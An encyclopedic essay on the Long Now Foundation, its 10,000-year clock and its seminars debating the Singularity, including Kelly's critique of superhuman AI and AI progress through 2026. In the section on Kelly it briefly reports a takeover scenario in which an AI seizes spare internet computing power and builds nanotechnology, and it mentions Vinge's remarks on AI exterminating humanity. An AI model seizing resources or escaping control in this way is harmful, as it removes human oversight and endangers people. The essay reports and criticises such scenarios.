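# The Long Now Foundation and its seminars on AI and the Singularity

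## The founders, the 10,000-year clock and pace layers

The Long Now Foundation is a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes thinking and responsibility on a scale of 10,000 years. Stewart Brand, Danny Hillis and Brian Eno founded it in 1996 with a circle of friends, most of them close to the technology business. "The long now" is their name for a present that includes the last 10,000 years and the next 10,000. The foundation writes years with five digits, such as 02026, so that its dates will still work in the year 10000. Its best-known project is a mechanical clock, hundreds of feet tall, inside a mountain in west Texas. It also keeps a public register of long-range bets, and since 2003 it has run a lecture series whose speakers have included both advocates and critics of the Singularity.

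The Singularity is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which technology creates minds that surpass humans in every way, after which nobody can foresee events. The clock is connected to this idea through Hillis, who had spent his career trying to build a machine that thinks before he thought of the clock.

### From an email to a nonprofit

When Hillis was a child in the 1960s, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000. Thirty years later they were still talking about the year 2000, and hardly anyone mentioned a later date. He liked to say that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life. He proposed a clock that would tick once a year, with a hand that moved once a century and a cuckoo that came out every millennium.

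In *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, Ialenti dates the idea for the clock to 1986. The Long Now Foundation's timeline starts later, with an email discussion among Hillis's friends in 1994. Wired, whose executive editor Kevin Kelly was one of those friends, published the proposal as an essay the next year. In that essay, *The Millennium Clock*, Hillis (1995) blamed the shrinking future partly on the three zeros in the date and partly on graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and computer memory per dollar. All of them seemed to shoot upward just past the turn of the century, to a point he called "The Singularity. The end of everything we know." If everything will have changed by 2030, there seems little reason to plan for it. Hillis countered this view with a story about New College, Oxford, where carpenters replaced the dining hall's oak beams using trees that the builders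 had planted for the purpose in 1386. He has since acknowledged that the story may be apocryphal.

Brand had created the Whole Earth Catalog, a do-it-yourself publication, in 1968 and later co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network. He told Hillis that a clock on this scale would need an organization behind it, and in June 1996 he incorporated one under the name Clock/Library. Brand also supplied the second half of that name. In a 2016 recording, Web of Stories' *The Clock of the Long Now*, Hillis recalled telling Brand that a clock captures only the steady, predictable side of time, not the side that evolves. He said Brand immediately suggested a library.

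Eno, a musician, supplied the name "Long Now" for both the clock and the foundation. He had moved from England to New York in the late 1970s and noticed that the people he met there used "now" to mean roughly this week. Peter Schwartz, a corporate futurist who practised scenario planning (preparing for several plausible futures instead of forecasting one), proposed the figure of 10,000 years. *The Clock of the Long Now* (Brand, 1998) explained that this is about how long ago the ice retreated and farming, towns and then cities began, and that an equal stretch forward seemed the natural match. Kelly, the investor Esther Dyson and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor also sat on the first board.

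Brand explained the founders' worry most clearly. He said that fast change makes the future unpredictable and so puts it out of reach, and that people stop feeling responsible for a future they cannot foresee. Hillis wanted an instrument that moved at the pace of the seasons rather than following any exponential curve.

### Hillis on thinking machines

Hillis studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and decided that the field would not advance with computers that did one thing at a time. He designed a massively parallel computer in which many simple processors each worked on their own piece of a problem and exchanged messages over a network. He called it the Connection Machine because the network was the hardest part. The project outgrew the university, and in 1983 he started a company, Thinking Machines, to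 build the machine.

Experts told Hillis that his parallel computer could not work, and cited Amdahl's law as proof. The law holds that if a share *s* of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can finish the job more than 1/*s* times faster. A job that is 5 percent sequential can therefore run at most 20 times faster. Hillis told Ferriss (2024), in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*, that he could not find the flaw at the time. He went ahead because the brain manages with components far slower than transistors, so he reasoned that parallel computing had to be possible somehow. He now says the experts wrongly assumed that the problem stays the same size, because people who get a bigger machine run bigger problems on it. His company built the fastest computers in the world for some years but failed as a business.

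By the mid-1990s Hillis had also given up on designing a mind piece by piece. In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, Hillis (1996) imagined an engineering project in which one team takes the vision box, another takes the grammar box, and each splits its box into smaller ones, after everybody has agreed on the interfaces. Brains do not divide up so neatly, and he guessed that the job would take three hundred years. He preferred to let programs evolve. To get one that sorts words alphabetically, he had the computer generate random sequences of instructions, a hundred million in his example, and run them all. It kept the best tenth, bred those by swapping subroutines between pairs, added mutations and repeated the cycle, at a few milliseconds a generation. The resulting program sorted better than anything he could write by hand, but he could not say how it worked.

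Hillis thought he would let an evolved program fly an airplane, since a human pilot is also a product of evolution and nobody can read the wiring of a pilot's brain either. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because passengers' trust in pilots rests on long experience with pilots and with people generally, while a newly evolved program has only its test results to support it. Hillis did see that the process was getting ahead of the people using it. Fast computers were helping to design faster ones, and he expected something incomprehensible within decades, possibly intelligent machines or a merging of people through telecommunications. "We're close to the singularity," he said, which he found both frightening and exciting.

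The breeding of programs did not become the main method of building AI. Developers of today's language models adjust the numerical weights of one large network until it predicts human text well. But as Hillis expected in 1996, the builders specify what they want rather than how to do it, and they cannot easily explain the result. He also suspected that much of human intelligence is a product of culture, so a thinking machine would have to take part in that culture.

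Hillis returned to this last point with Ferriss in December 2024, using his old fable "The Songs of Eden". In it, monkeys repeat one another's grunts. The catchier grunts spread, and the monkeys with an ear for them do better. Over time, these songs become human ideas and the monkeys become creatures able to hold them. Human intelligence is the partnership of the two. On this view, a language model gives the songs a new host, which Hillis called "human intelligence on an artificial substrate". He thought the models available then were mostly imitating and just starting to go further, and added that children also begin by imitating.

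Hillis (2019) argued in *Emergences* that the danger of machines acquiring their own goals has already been realized in a similar form, because corporations and nation states are superintelligences. The word usually means an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, but he used it for things much stronger than people in some respects and much weaker in others. These organizations drift toward goals that none of their founders, owners, staff or customers chose. He attributed this to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics that says a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. No single person has as many as Google, so nobody controls it alone. The law concerns complete control; a driver can steer a car without matching every state of the engine. Hillis argued that people who want rules to restrain a superintelligence should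 first work out rules for corporations, which ought to be easier.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik immediately objected. She argued that people had become healthier and safer over the same period that corporations and modern states grew up with industrialization, so she saw no reason in principle why the goals of these institutions must conflict with human ones. Hillis agreed that people still had influence but worried about the balance of power, because information technology had done more to help large companies hold together and act than to help individuals push back.

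### How the clock works

The clock is powered by the temperature difference between day and night. According to Physics Today's *Time for the future*, stainless-steel bellows near the top of the shaft expand and contract as the air warms and cools, which lifts five-ton weights. As the weights sink, they drive the clock's mechanism. Hillis says the clock stores enough energy to keep running through a few decades of volcanic haze.

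A titanium pendulum, 3 meters long and weighing 110 kilograms, keeps time. Every pendulum drifts, so the clock checks its time against the sun. Sunlight enters through a sapphire window at the summit and heats a chamber of air, which expands and triggers a mechanical signal when the sun reaches its highest point. This rarely happens at exactly noon by the clock, because Earth's orbit is an ellipse and its axis is tilted. The sun peaks about 15 minutes before clock noon in early November and about 15 minutes after it in mid-February. A specially shaped piece of metal, the Equation of Time Cam, provides the correction for each date and allows for slow changes in Earth's spin and the direction of its axis over the 10,000 years.

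For Hillis, the hardest design problem was whether the clock should depend on people. He wanted visitors to wind it but also wanted it to keep running without them. He designed a clock that always keeps the time but shows it only on request. A visitor finds the dials stopped at the date and hour of the previous visit, turns a wheel, and watches the sun, moon and calendar run forward until they reach the present. Hillis says his years as a designer at Disney, where he went after Thinking Machines closed, made him think about the visit as a story.

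Ringing the bells takes more work. Two or three people push a capstan to lift a 10,000-pound weight, and at noon ten bells sound in an order that no earlier visitor has heard. A chain of slotted wheels, which turn steady rotation into separate steps, sets the order by a procedure that Hillis and Eno devised. Ten bells, each struck once, can ring in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders, enough for about 9,935 years at one a day. Nine bells would run out of new orders after 994 years, so the project needs ten. The 65-year shortfall hardly matters, since the bells will normally ring only on days when somebody has made the climb.

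Reaching the clock takes most of a day on foot through desert. Hillis picked a remote site because things tend to survive in out-of-the-way places, and he has thought from the start that people are a greater threat to the clock than rust. He wrote in 1995 that people scrap an object for parts if they stop caring about it, and that if they care too much, it becomes a symbol that somebody will eventually destroy.

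### The Texas site and who paid for it

The Long Now Foundation bought 180 acres of mountain in Nevada in 1999 for the great clock, and intended the one in Texas as practice. The practice clock needed such durable materials and so much excavation that it became the real one. Workers bored the vertical shaft, 500 feet deep and 12 feet wide, in 2011 or soon after, and a robotic saw then took nearly two years to cut a spiral staircase into its wall. Workers began assembling the large parts underground in 2018, and the bells first rang in 2022. In September 2026 the foundation still described the clock as under assembly.

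Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided the mountain and the money. McCallister's *Installation Progresses On Bezos-Backed 10,000-Year Clock* (February 2018) put his contribution at $42 million, and later accounts have repeated the number. But in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024), Hillis wrote that nobody yet knew the final cost and that the underground space had cost more than the clock inside it.

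The foundation did not pay for this clock and does not own it. Hillis says it has never spent its own funds on building any of the clocks. Private patrons also paid for the two earlier ones. The first, a prototype, bonged twice on the last night of 1999 and is now in London's Science Museum. The second, a planetary display, was finished in 2005. The foundation contributed years of stewardship and its credibility, and Hillis thinks no one would have considered funding such a clock without that credibility.

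### Pace layers

Brand set out this thinking in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999). The book's most lasting idea is a diagram of civilization as six layers that change at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. He had borrowed the principle from architecture, where furniture moves in a day, wiring lasts for years and foundations last as long as the building.

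Fast layers such as fashion and commerce are where people experiment. Most of what they produce disappears, and the little that proves itself settles into the layers below. The slow layers preserve what has lasted and limit what the fast ones can do. They also absorb shocks, so a bad season can ruin some shops without bringing down the roads or the courts. Each layer has to allow its neighbors to change at their own pace. Brand thought the slow layers hold the power even though the fast ones get all the attention.

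Brand used the Soviet Union as an example of what happens when one layer ignores the pace of the others. Its government, a middle layer, tried to ignore the limits set by culture and nature below it and forced the tempo of five-year plans on the commerce and art above it. Brand thought this doomed the government because it lost support from below and new ideas from above. This is a tidy explanation, but it was made after the fact. The model gives no rates of change and no way to tell in advance how much strain between layers is too much, so it is useful for raising questions but poor for making predictions.

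In 1998 Brand said that one could say more about agriculture a hundred years out than about the web ten years out. Uncertainty about the fast layers need not spread to everything, and if it doesn't, rapid technical change is a poor reason to give up on the long term. A clock that keeps the pace of the seasons is an attempt to direct some attention to the slower layers.

### The case against the clock

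Wired, which had launched the idea of the clock, also published the harshest attack on it. In that 2020 piece, Ialenti reports, the political scientist David Karpf called the clock a "Gilded Age distraction" and described it as art by and for the ultra-rich, praised by futurists who tell the technology elite what it likes to hear. In 2012 the philosopher Michelle Bastian had already pointed to the different sense of time Bezos was building at Amazon, with its one-click orders and short-term labor. Together, these critics charge that Bezos bought a monument to long-term thinking while his business thrives on short time horizons, and that the money and admiration could have gone to something future people will need. Ialenti names slowing climate change as the obvious candidate.

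Ialenti, an anthropologist who camped with the foundation's members in Nevada, partly defends the clock. He notes that the film *The Smurfs 2* had a budget of $105 million. The comparison shows that the clock's cost is small, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the film was never presented as a service to posterity. His better argument is that cathedrals and pyramids also came from privilege and still move people who know nothing about their patrons.

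Hillis answers that people have many objects that connect them with the past but almost none that connect them with the future. Science fiction offers particular futures, while a clock leaves the future open and reminds people that it is large and worth improving. He says he often meets people who had never taken 10,000 years seriously until they heard about the clock. This evidence is anecdotal, and no one seems to have measured whether the clock changes people's behavior.

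In 1995, Hillis described a cheaper alternative to building the clock. The magician Teller had advised him to make a convincing documentary about building and hiding it, without actually building one. Hillis said then that Teller was right "in a way", and he still holds that the clock's main value lies in the story. His case for spending the money therefore depends on a further claim, that a real clock ticking in a real mountain gives the story weight it would otherwise lack. That is plausible, but it is a lot to expect from a shaft 500 feet deep. However, Bezos is paying for it, not the foundation's donors.

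### Who runs the foundation now

Alexander Rose, whom the founders hired in 1997 as their first employee, led the organization for most of its life. He stepped down as executive director after more than 26 years to focus on the clock and research into long-lived institutions. Rebecca Lendl, previously chief operating officer of the Center for Humane Technology, succeeded him. She may have left or be leaving, because in September 2026 the Long Now Foundation's *Rebecca Lendl* page still listed her as executive director, but the biography below described her tenure as complete. Mick Costigan, who leads the futures team at the software company Salesforce, chairs the board. He came to San Francisco in 2007 to work at Global Business Network, the consultancy that Brand and Schwartz helped found, and joined Long Now as a member the same year.

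## The Singularity debated: three seminars from 2004 to 2007, and Kevin Kelly's objection

The foundation also needed to reach people who would never visit its mountain site in Texas. On November 14, 2003, Brian Eno opened its Seminars About Long-term Thinking with a free lecture at Fort Mason, on the San Francisco waterfront. Upcoming (2003), an events calendar, listed the hall's capacity as about 700, but Rosenberg (2003), in *Eno time*, described a line that stretched through the parking lot gate and said many people had to listen to a piped-in feed.

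Monthly talks followed, which Brand curated and hosted. The audience wrote down questions, and Brand published a summary afterwards. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Seminars About Long-term Thinking* page, the talks were meant to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare." In 2004 the speakers covered asteroid strikes over the next 100,000 years, depopulation and human life extension.

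The Singularity was an awkward subject for such a series. Vinge had written that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he was right, and if nobody can foresee anything beyond that point, there is little use in planning for 2100, let alone for the year 12000. The foundation invited Vinge to speak about this after hearing from a critic and an enthusiast.

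### Sterling's doubts

The critic was Bruce Sterling, a science fiction writer and technology journalist, who spoke in June 2004. He traced the idea to a conversation in the 1950s between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge writes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his own version first appeared in print in the magazine Omni in January 1983.

The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004) reports that Sterling's main complaint was that the whole argument depends on the word "intelligence", which nobody had defined. He compared this to dividing by zero, since you can reach infinite speed if the term is vague enough. He also thought the idea flattered intellectuals, who liked to hear that more of what they already had would make them godlike.

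The complaint weakens the case for smooth curves of rising intelligence, since plotting a curve requires a unit of measurement. It counts less against the possibility of a runaway process, which requires only that machines be better than people at designing the next machines. People can test for that without settling what intelligence is.

He then looked for earlier events that had seemed to mark a break in history, and named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb suddenly changed the world and people greeted it as a new era, but it ended up as another tool and another problem. LSD only felt like a transformation, and the internet survived viruses even though they did multiply exponentially. These are good examples of people overestimating a novelty, but Vinge's argument relies on something that can invent its own successor, which none of the three could do.

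If a Singularity came anyway, Sterling expected the people living after it to find most things banal. He thought there would be several Singularities on different schedules, and that they would be messy and keep coming. Vinge had said that without superhuman minds we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, and Sterling answered that this was a fair description of 2004.

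He did take the danger seriously enough to ask how a society might slow a runaway technology. It could create a "Relinquishment Nobel", giving its highest scientific honors for restraint instead of for the most dangerous discoveries. It could let commerce destroy the prestige of science by turning researchers into corporate employees. Or it could wait until the technology had leveled a few cities, after which a world government with intense surveillance would probably suppress it. Only the prize is a policy anyone would choose. AI research has since sped up, even though it has gone through much of the commercialization he described.

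Sterling also worried that believers in the Singularity saw no need to persuade voters or raise money, because they had a smooth line on a graph and thought the future would happen to them regardless.

### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In September 2005, the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil spoke to an audience of 650 at the Herbst Theatre. He had already bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass for human by 2029. He showed many smooth exponential trends, including transistors per chip, the price of memory, internet traffic and the cost of reading DNA. He argued that technology and evolution progress exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next, a rule he called the law of accelerating returns.

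According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he said that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000, and the next 100 as much as the last 20,000. The sums are easy to check. Say the coming decade runs at twice today's rate, the one after it at four times, and so on. In years of progress at today's rate, nine decades then hold

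10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512) = 10,220

and a tenth decade, at 1,024 times today's rate, brings the total to 20,460.

So the figures work if "the last 10,000 years" means 10,000 years of progress at today's rate. Actual progress over that period was much slower. If the doubling also ran backward, the past decade would count for 10 years of progress, the one before for 5, and the one before that for 2.5. All of history would add up to 20 years, which the next decade would match. Either the claim about the past is imprecise or the law has not held for most of the past.

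The total also depends heavily on the doubling continuing for all 90 years, since the ninth decade supplies half of it. If the doubling stopped after 50 years and progress continued at the rate it had reached, the 90 years would contain 1,900 years of progress instead of 10,220. If each doubling took 15 years instead of ten, they would contain 1,890.

Kurzweil expected no slowdown because a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He could point to the Human Genome Project, which skeptics had dismissed as a failure ten years into its fifteen-year schedule and which finished on time. Processor clock speed, one of the trends he showed, was leveling off at about that time, and chipmakers got around this by putting several processors on each chip. But his trends covered only information technology, and he needed a law about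 progress in general. To connect the two, he relied on a forecast that information technology "is encompassing everything". He also expected computers to have disappeared into clothing and bodies by 2010, with images projected straight onto the retina, but in 2010 people were carrying smartphones.

Five months earlier, Vinge (2005) had warned USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." He said exponential growth can collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce our successors. He thought the last outcome was the most likely, barring disaster, but told his listeners to prepare for the others.

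Brand, the inventor of pace layers, asked through Kelly whether anything would or should remain slow. After a long silence, Kurzweil said that even meditation would go quicker, then paused again and added that it might seem slow.

### Vinge on being wrong

Vinge, who had taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, spoke on February 15, 2007. Since his idea of the Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical, he talked about futures in which he was mistaken, though he did not think he was. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Brand's summary, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), omits "non-catastrophic" and reports that he called it the most likely outcome. This makes him sound more optimistic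 than he was, because the notes leave open the possibility that a catastrophe is more likely.

AI was not high among the catastrophes Vinge feared. He thought machines would be wise enough to keep people around as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it, and Vinge answered, "About four hours."

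The line assumes that wisdom develops on its own soon after power. It also assumes a hard takeoff, Vinge's term for a transition that takes days or hours. In his USENIX talk, he said such a takeoff was tailor-made for nightmares. He thought a soft takeoff, lasting years, would leave time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds, but the dangerous period could then last for years too. A backup also would not need to include all eight billion people.

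Vinge's scenario for a world without the Singularity began with nobody ever working out how to "do the software". Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Automation makes accidents bigger. A human controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Customers stop paying for faster chips they cannot use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) fails even though physics would allow it to continue. Research into new materials stagnates for lack of better computers. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no software can fully use. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined nerds in the old-folks homes of 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

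To show what might come next, Vinge drew tens of thousands of years of past and future on one graph. The horizontal axis shows world population, and the vertical axis shows the power of the largest single source people could build. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the quantity. The line starts at the lower left with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts. It passes a billion people and one-megawatt steam engines, and reaches plants of 13 gigawatts, about 40 million times the power at the start. The graph has no time axis, and the Black Death barely shows on the line. He found the line's steadiness impressive, but wondered whether we had seen the whole story.

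In the scenario A Return to MADness, environmental stress that a Singularity might have cured drives nations back to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the policy of deterring nuclear attack by guaranteeing retaliation. After one "bad afternoon", the line on the graph turns back to the left across the top, as population collapses while technology is still at its height. The survivors dwindle to extinction. Vinge was skeptical of some of the best-known predictions about nuclear war, including nuclear winter. He was frightened that war planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable, and that very clever people work at reaching it. He thought people had become so absorbed by nuclear terrorism that they had forgotten how narrowly the world got through the years from 1970 to 1990.

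In the hopeful scenario, the Golden Age, population falls peacefully to around three billion, everyone has a high standard of living, and education and the internet help ordinary people behave more wisely than their elites. Vinge wanted research on longer, healthier lives to help bring this about. He argued that nobody has ever met someone who is still young at 300, but that a person who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care about that future. He compared the benefit of having such people to the advantage early tribes got from members who lived to between 35 and 65.

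Vinge feared that The Wheel of Time was much more plausible than The Golden Age. In this scenario, disasters eventually happen even to careful planners, so civilization repeatedly falls and recovers, and its heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig out lost programs. According to Brand's summary, Vinge ranked this as the most probable of the three scenarios, but the notes compare it only with The Golden Age. Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such falls would be or how long recovery would take, except that the worst could kill everyone.

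He based his case for settlements off Earth on that ignorance. People can't tell from their own experience which diet is dangerous, so researchers have to follow thousands of people for decades to find out. Humanity similarly has only one civilization to observe. Self-sufficient colonies would keep some people alive if Earth failed, and over thousands of years they would also provide many separate histories, whose inhabitants could compare their experiences by radio. He answered the usual complaint about distance by saying that the stars are not too far in the long now.

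Vinge most readily granted the objection that the plan adds danger in the short run, because cheap access to space comes very close to being a weapon of mass destruction. He could only hope the added danger was small. He still wanted governments to refuse any big human spaceflight program that did not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold. Those costs had been stuck at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram since about 1980. He suggested prizes and guaranteed orders for whoever could launch cheaply, but he thought an arms race was the most likely route to lower costs.

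### Kelly against thinkism

Kelly, a founding board member, accepted that superhuman machines were possible in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He thought one might well emerge before 2045. But he wrote that if people recognized it on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario popular among believers in the Singularity, in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out in a few hours how proteins fold, orders some by email, and within days is building nanotechnology. He said this confuses intelligence with work, and he called the belief that thought alone is enough "thinkism". He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the literature, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and a cell's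 metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider. Simulations help, but checking them against the real thing takes time.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply, pointed out that people often have all the pieces of an invention for centuries without assembling them. The Romans, for example, could have built hot-air balloons. So a better mind might need ten experiments where we need a thousand, and it could run them faster and in parallel. This fairly corrects Kelly's stronger statements, since he couldn't know how much undiscovered knowledge already lay in existing data. But needing fewer experiments helps only if none of them is slow.

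Kelly's positive vision was of AI as a utility. *A New Kind of Mind* (Kelly, 2010) proposed adding a little cheap intelligence to existing processes wherever we now use electricity, and predicted that this would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification. In his book *The Inevitable* (2016), Kelly called adding intelligence in this way "cognifying".

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, went further and called superhuman AI a myth. His text, which is also on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, attacks five assumptions:

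1. AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate. Kelly found exponential growth only in the resources going in.
2. Developers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like ours. Kelly replied that human minds are specialized too, and that a design which does everything does nothing best.
3. Silicon can hold human intelligence. He thought a truly human-like mind would need human-like tissue to run at a useful speed, and that it is cheaper to make a human.
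4. Intelligence can expand without limit. No other physical quantity is known to, and the ceiling might be close to us.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. This is thinkism again.

Kelly's list rests on the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers thousands of hiding places and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so he argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answered with an example from baseball. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every major league center fielder is better than the blogger at all three, and so is plainly the better player. The post added that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on all five points, because it would only have to outperform us, not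 be human or unlimited.

So the word "meaningless" is wrong. Kelly also predicted that no single machine will beat people at everything, a separate claim that he admitted could be wrong.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Vinge's software premise has failed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On largely software tasks, this length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

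The first symptom on Vinge's 2007 list was that making software would remain a job for software engineering. In discussing the approach to the Singularity, his USENIX talk had described how programming would become training and teaching once hardware was fast enough for neural networks. Developers got past that limit this way, without ever learning to write a mind by hand.

The same numbers count against Kelly's 2017 statement that AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Task length measures AI's output rather than its inputs, though it is not the same as smartness. Kelly's view that machine minds are uneven holds up better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the same research. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's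 staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In mathematics, most of the work is thinking. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reduced it to about 2.371. Many expected the true minimum to be 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that 2.25 is achievable, and another in November that nothing lower is. Outside mathematicians re-proved the October result, and Shpilka (2026) set out a concrete version of the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI formalized the exponent in the proof checker Lean. None of this required an experiment.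 But the theorem concerns very large tables and won't change practical computing, so Kelly could still consider it thought without results.

Kelly's objection is harder to defend for AI research. In 2017 he said there was no evidence that merely thinking about intelligence creates more of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. AI researchers still need experiments, as Kelly said, but theirs run on computers, so more chips and better code can speed them up.

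On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. In the trial, 320 patients at 47 centers in China take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界. Using many centers is the kind of parallel experiment that *Think Twice* recommended, and it speeds up recruitment. But it cannot shorten the 52 weeks, because the trial measures how much lung capacity a patient loses in a year.

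## Talks on AI and human survival since 2008, and the link to longtermism

The three seminars on the Singularity were unusual for the series. The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar List View* has 285 entries, from Eno's lecture in 2003 to the autumn of 2024. These cover 266 separate events, because a relay of conversations among 19 speakers is listed once as a whole and again in 19 parts. Going by title alone, 19 events (7 percent) were about AI, robots or the future of computing, and 13 (5 percent) were about extinction, collapse or a disaster on that scale.

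Both counts include loosely related talks. The second includes talks on Easter Island and asteroids, and Sam Harris's *The View from the End of the World*, which was largely about religion. Only eight of the 19 talks in the first count concern machine minds, including the three by Sterling, Kurzweil and Vinge. For comparison, the archivist Rick Prelinger's yearly show of old film of San Francisco has 17 entries.

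The share of talks about AI rose in 2025. Ten episodes of the Long Now Foundation podcast came from that year's talks, and five were mainly about AI. So AI was a side interest for two decades and became a central one only after chatbots had reached the general public.

### Eagleman and Rees on survival

In April 2010 the neuroscientist David Eagleman gave a talk called *Six Easy Steps to Avert the Collapse of Civilization*. He argued that earlier civilizations had collapsed from a few recurring causes, including epidemics, lost knowledge, late warnings and tyranny, and that the internet helps against each of them. It lets people work remotely during an epidemic, keeps copies of books in many places, and can warn people of a disaster before it reaches them. The COVID-19 pandemic tested the first of these claims in 2020, when millions of office workers switched to working from home.

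The plan's weakness is that Eagleman's remedies all depend on the same network, which needs electricity. A severe solar storm or a large cyberattack could disable several of them at once, and he has written about both dangers.

Four months later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and then president of the Royal Society, spoke in a planetarium above Oakland. Brand reported in his summary for the Long Now Foundation (2010) that Rees put civilization's chances of getting through this century intact at about 50-50. Rees then explained why the odds matter so much. The sun has six billion years left, more than half its life, so evolution may not be even halfway through. Any creatures alive when the sun dies will be as different from us as we are from bacteria. Astronomers have found no sign of life anywhere else, and if there is none, people alive now could prevent everything that might have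 come after them.

The 50-50 figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, and failing to survive "intact" could mean either collapse or extinction. A civilization that collapsed and took a thousand years to recover would still have nearly all of the six billion years ahead of it, while an extinct one would have none. Others are more optimistic than Rees, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, another speaker in the series, who has bet against one of Rees's darker forecasts.

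Rees returned in January 2019. The Long Now Foundation notes in *Prospects for Humanity* (2019) that he had examined extreme threats from nuclear weapons, biotechnology, AI, climate change and terrorism in an earlier book. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) explained why governments respond so weakly to such threats. According to Rees, medieval people expected their grandchildren to live much as they did, while we expect our grandchildren's lives to be very different and do nothing because no single scenario seems likely enough to commit to. Brand had offered nearly the same diagnosis as a reason for the clock.

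### The Manual for Civilization

One of Eagleman's six steps was to avoid losing knowledge, and the Long Now Foundation has a project for that too. In 2014 it opened the Interval, a bar and café at Fort Mason, and began filling the shelves with the Manual for Civilization, a collection of the roughly 3,500 books most essential for sustaining or rebuilding civilization. The foundation asked its board, staff, members, the bar's donors, and people with large collections or special expertise which books they would want on an island or a "small hostile planetoid". Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, described a plan to open with 1,000 volumes, then hold a yearly review where people could argue for adding or removing titles while the total stayed fixed.

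Kelly had proposed a stricter collection, the Library of Utility. As the Long Now Foundation quotes the proposal, it would leave out literature, history, philosophy and children's books, and hold only the practical knowledge needed to recreate infrastructure and technology. The Manual became much broader. For example, the critic Maria Popova contributed a list of books on how to live.

In *33 Books on How to Live*, Popova (2014) recounts that the foundation asked her for a book list immediately after she pointed out that Brand's list of 76 books included only one and a half by a woman. The imbalance is also a practical problem, because people choosing books for survivors will tend to overlook the work that somebody else has always done for them.

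The foundation has not announced that the collection is complete. *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?*, a foundation page from Rose's time as director, described the project as "working toward" 3,500 books. The foundation's *Donate* page now advertises a floor-to-ceiling library and 30,000 visitors a year to the Interval, but does not give the number of books. The site's menu of projects does not list the Manual.

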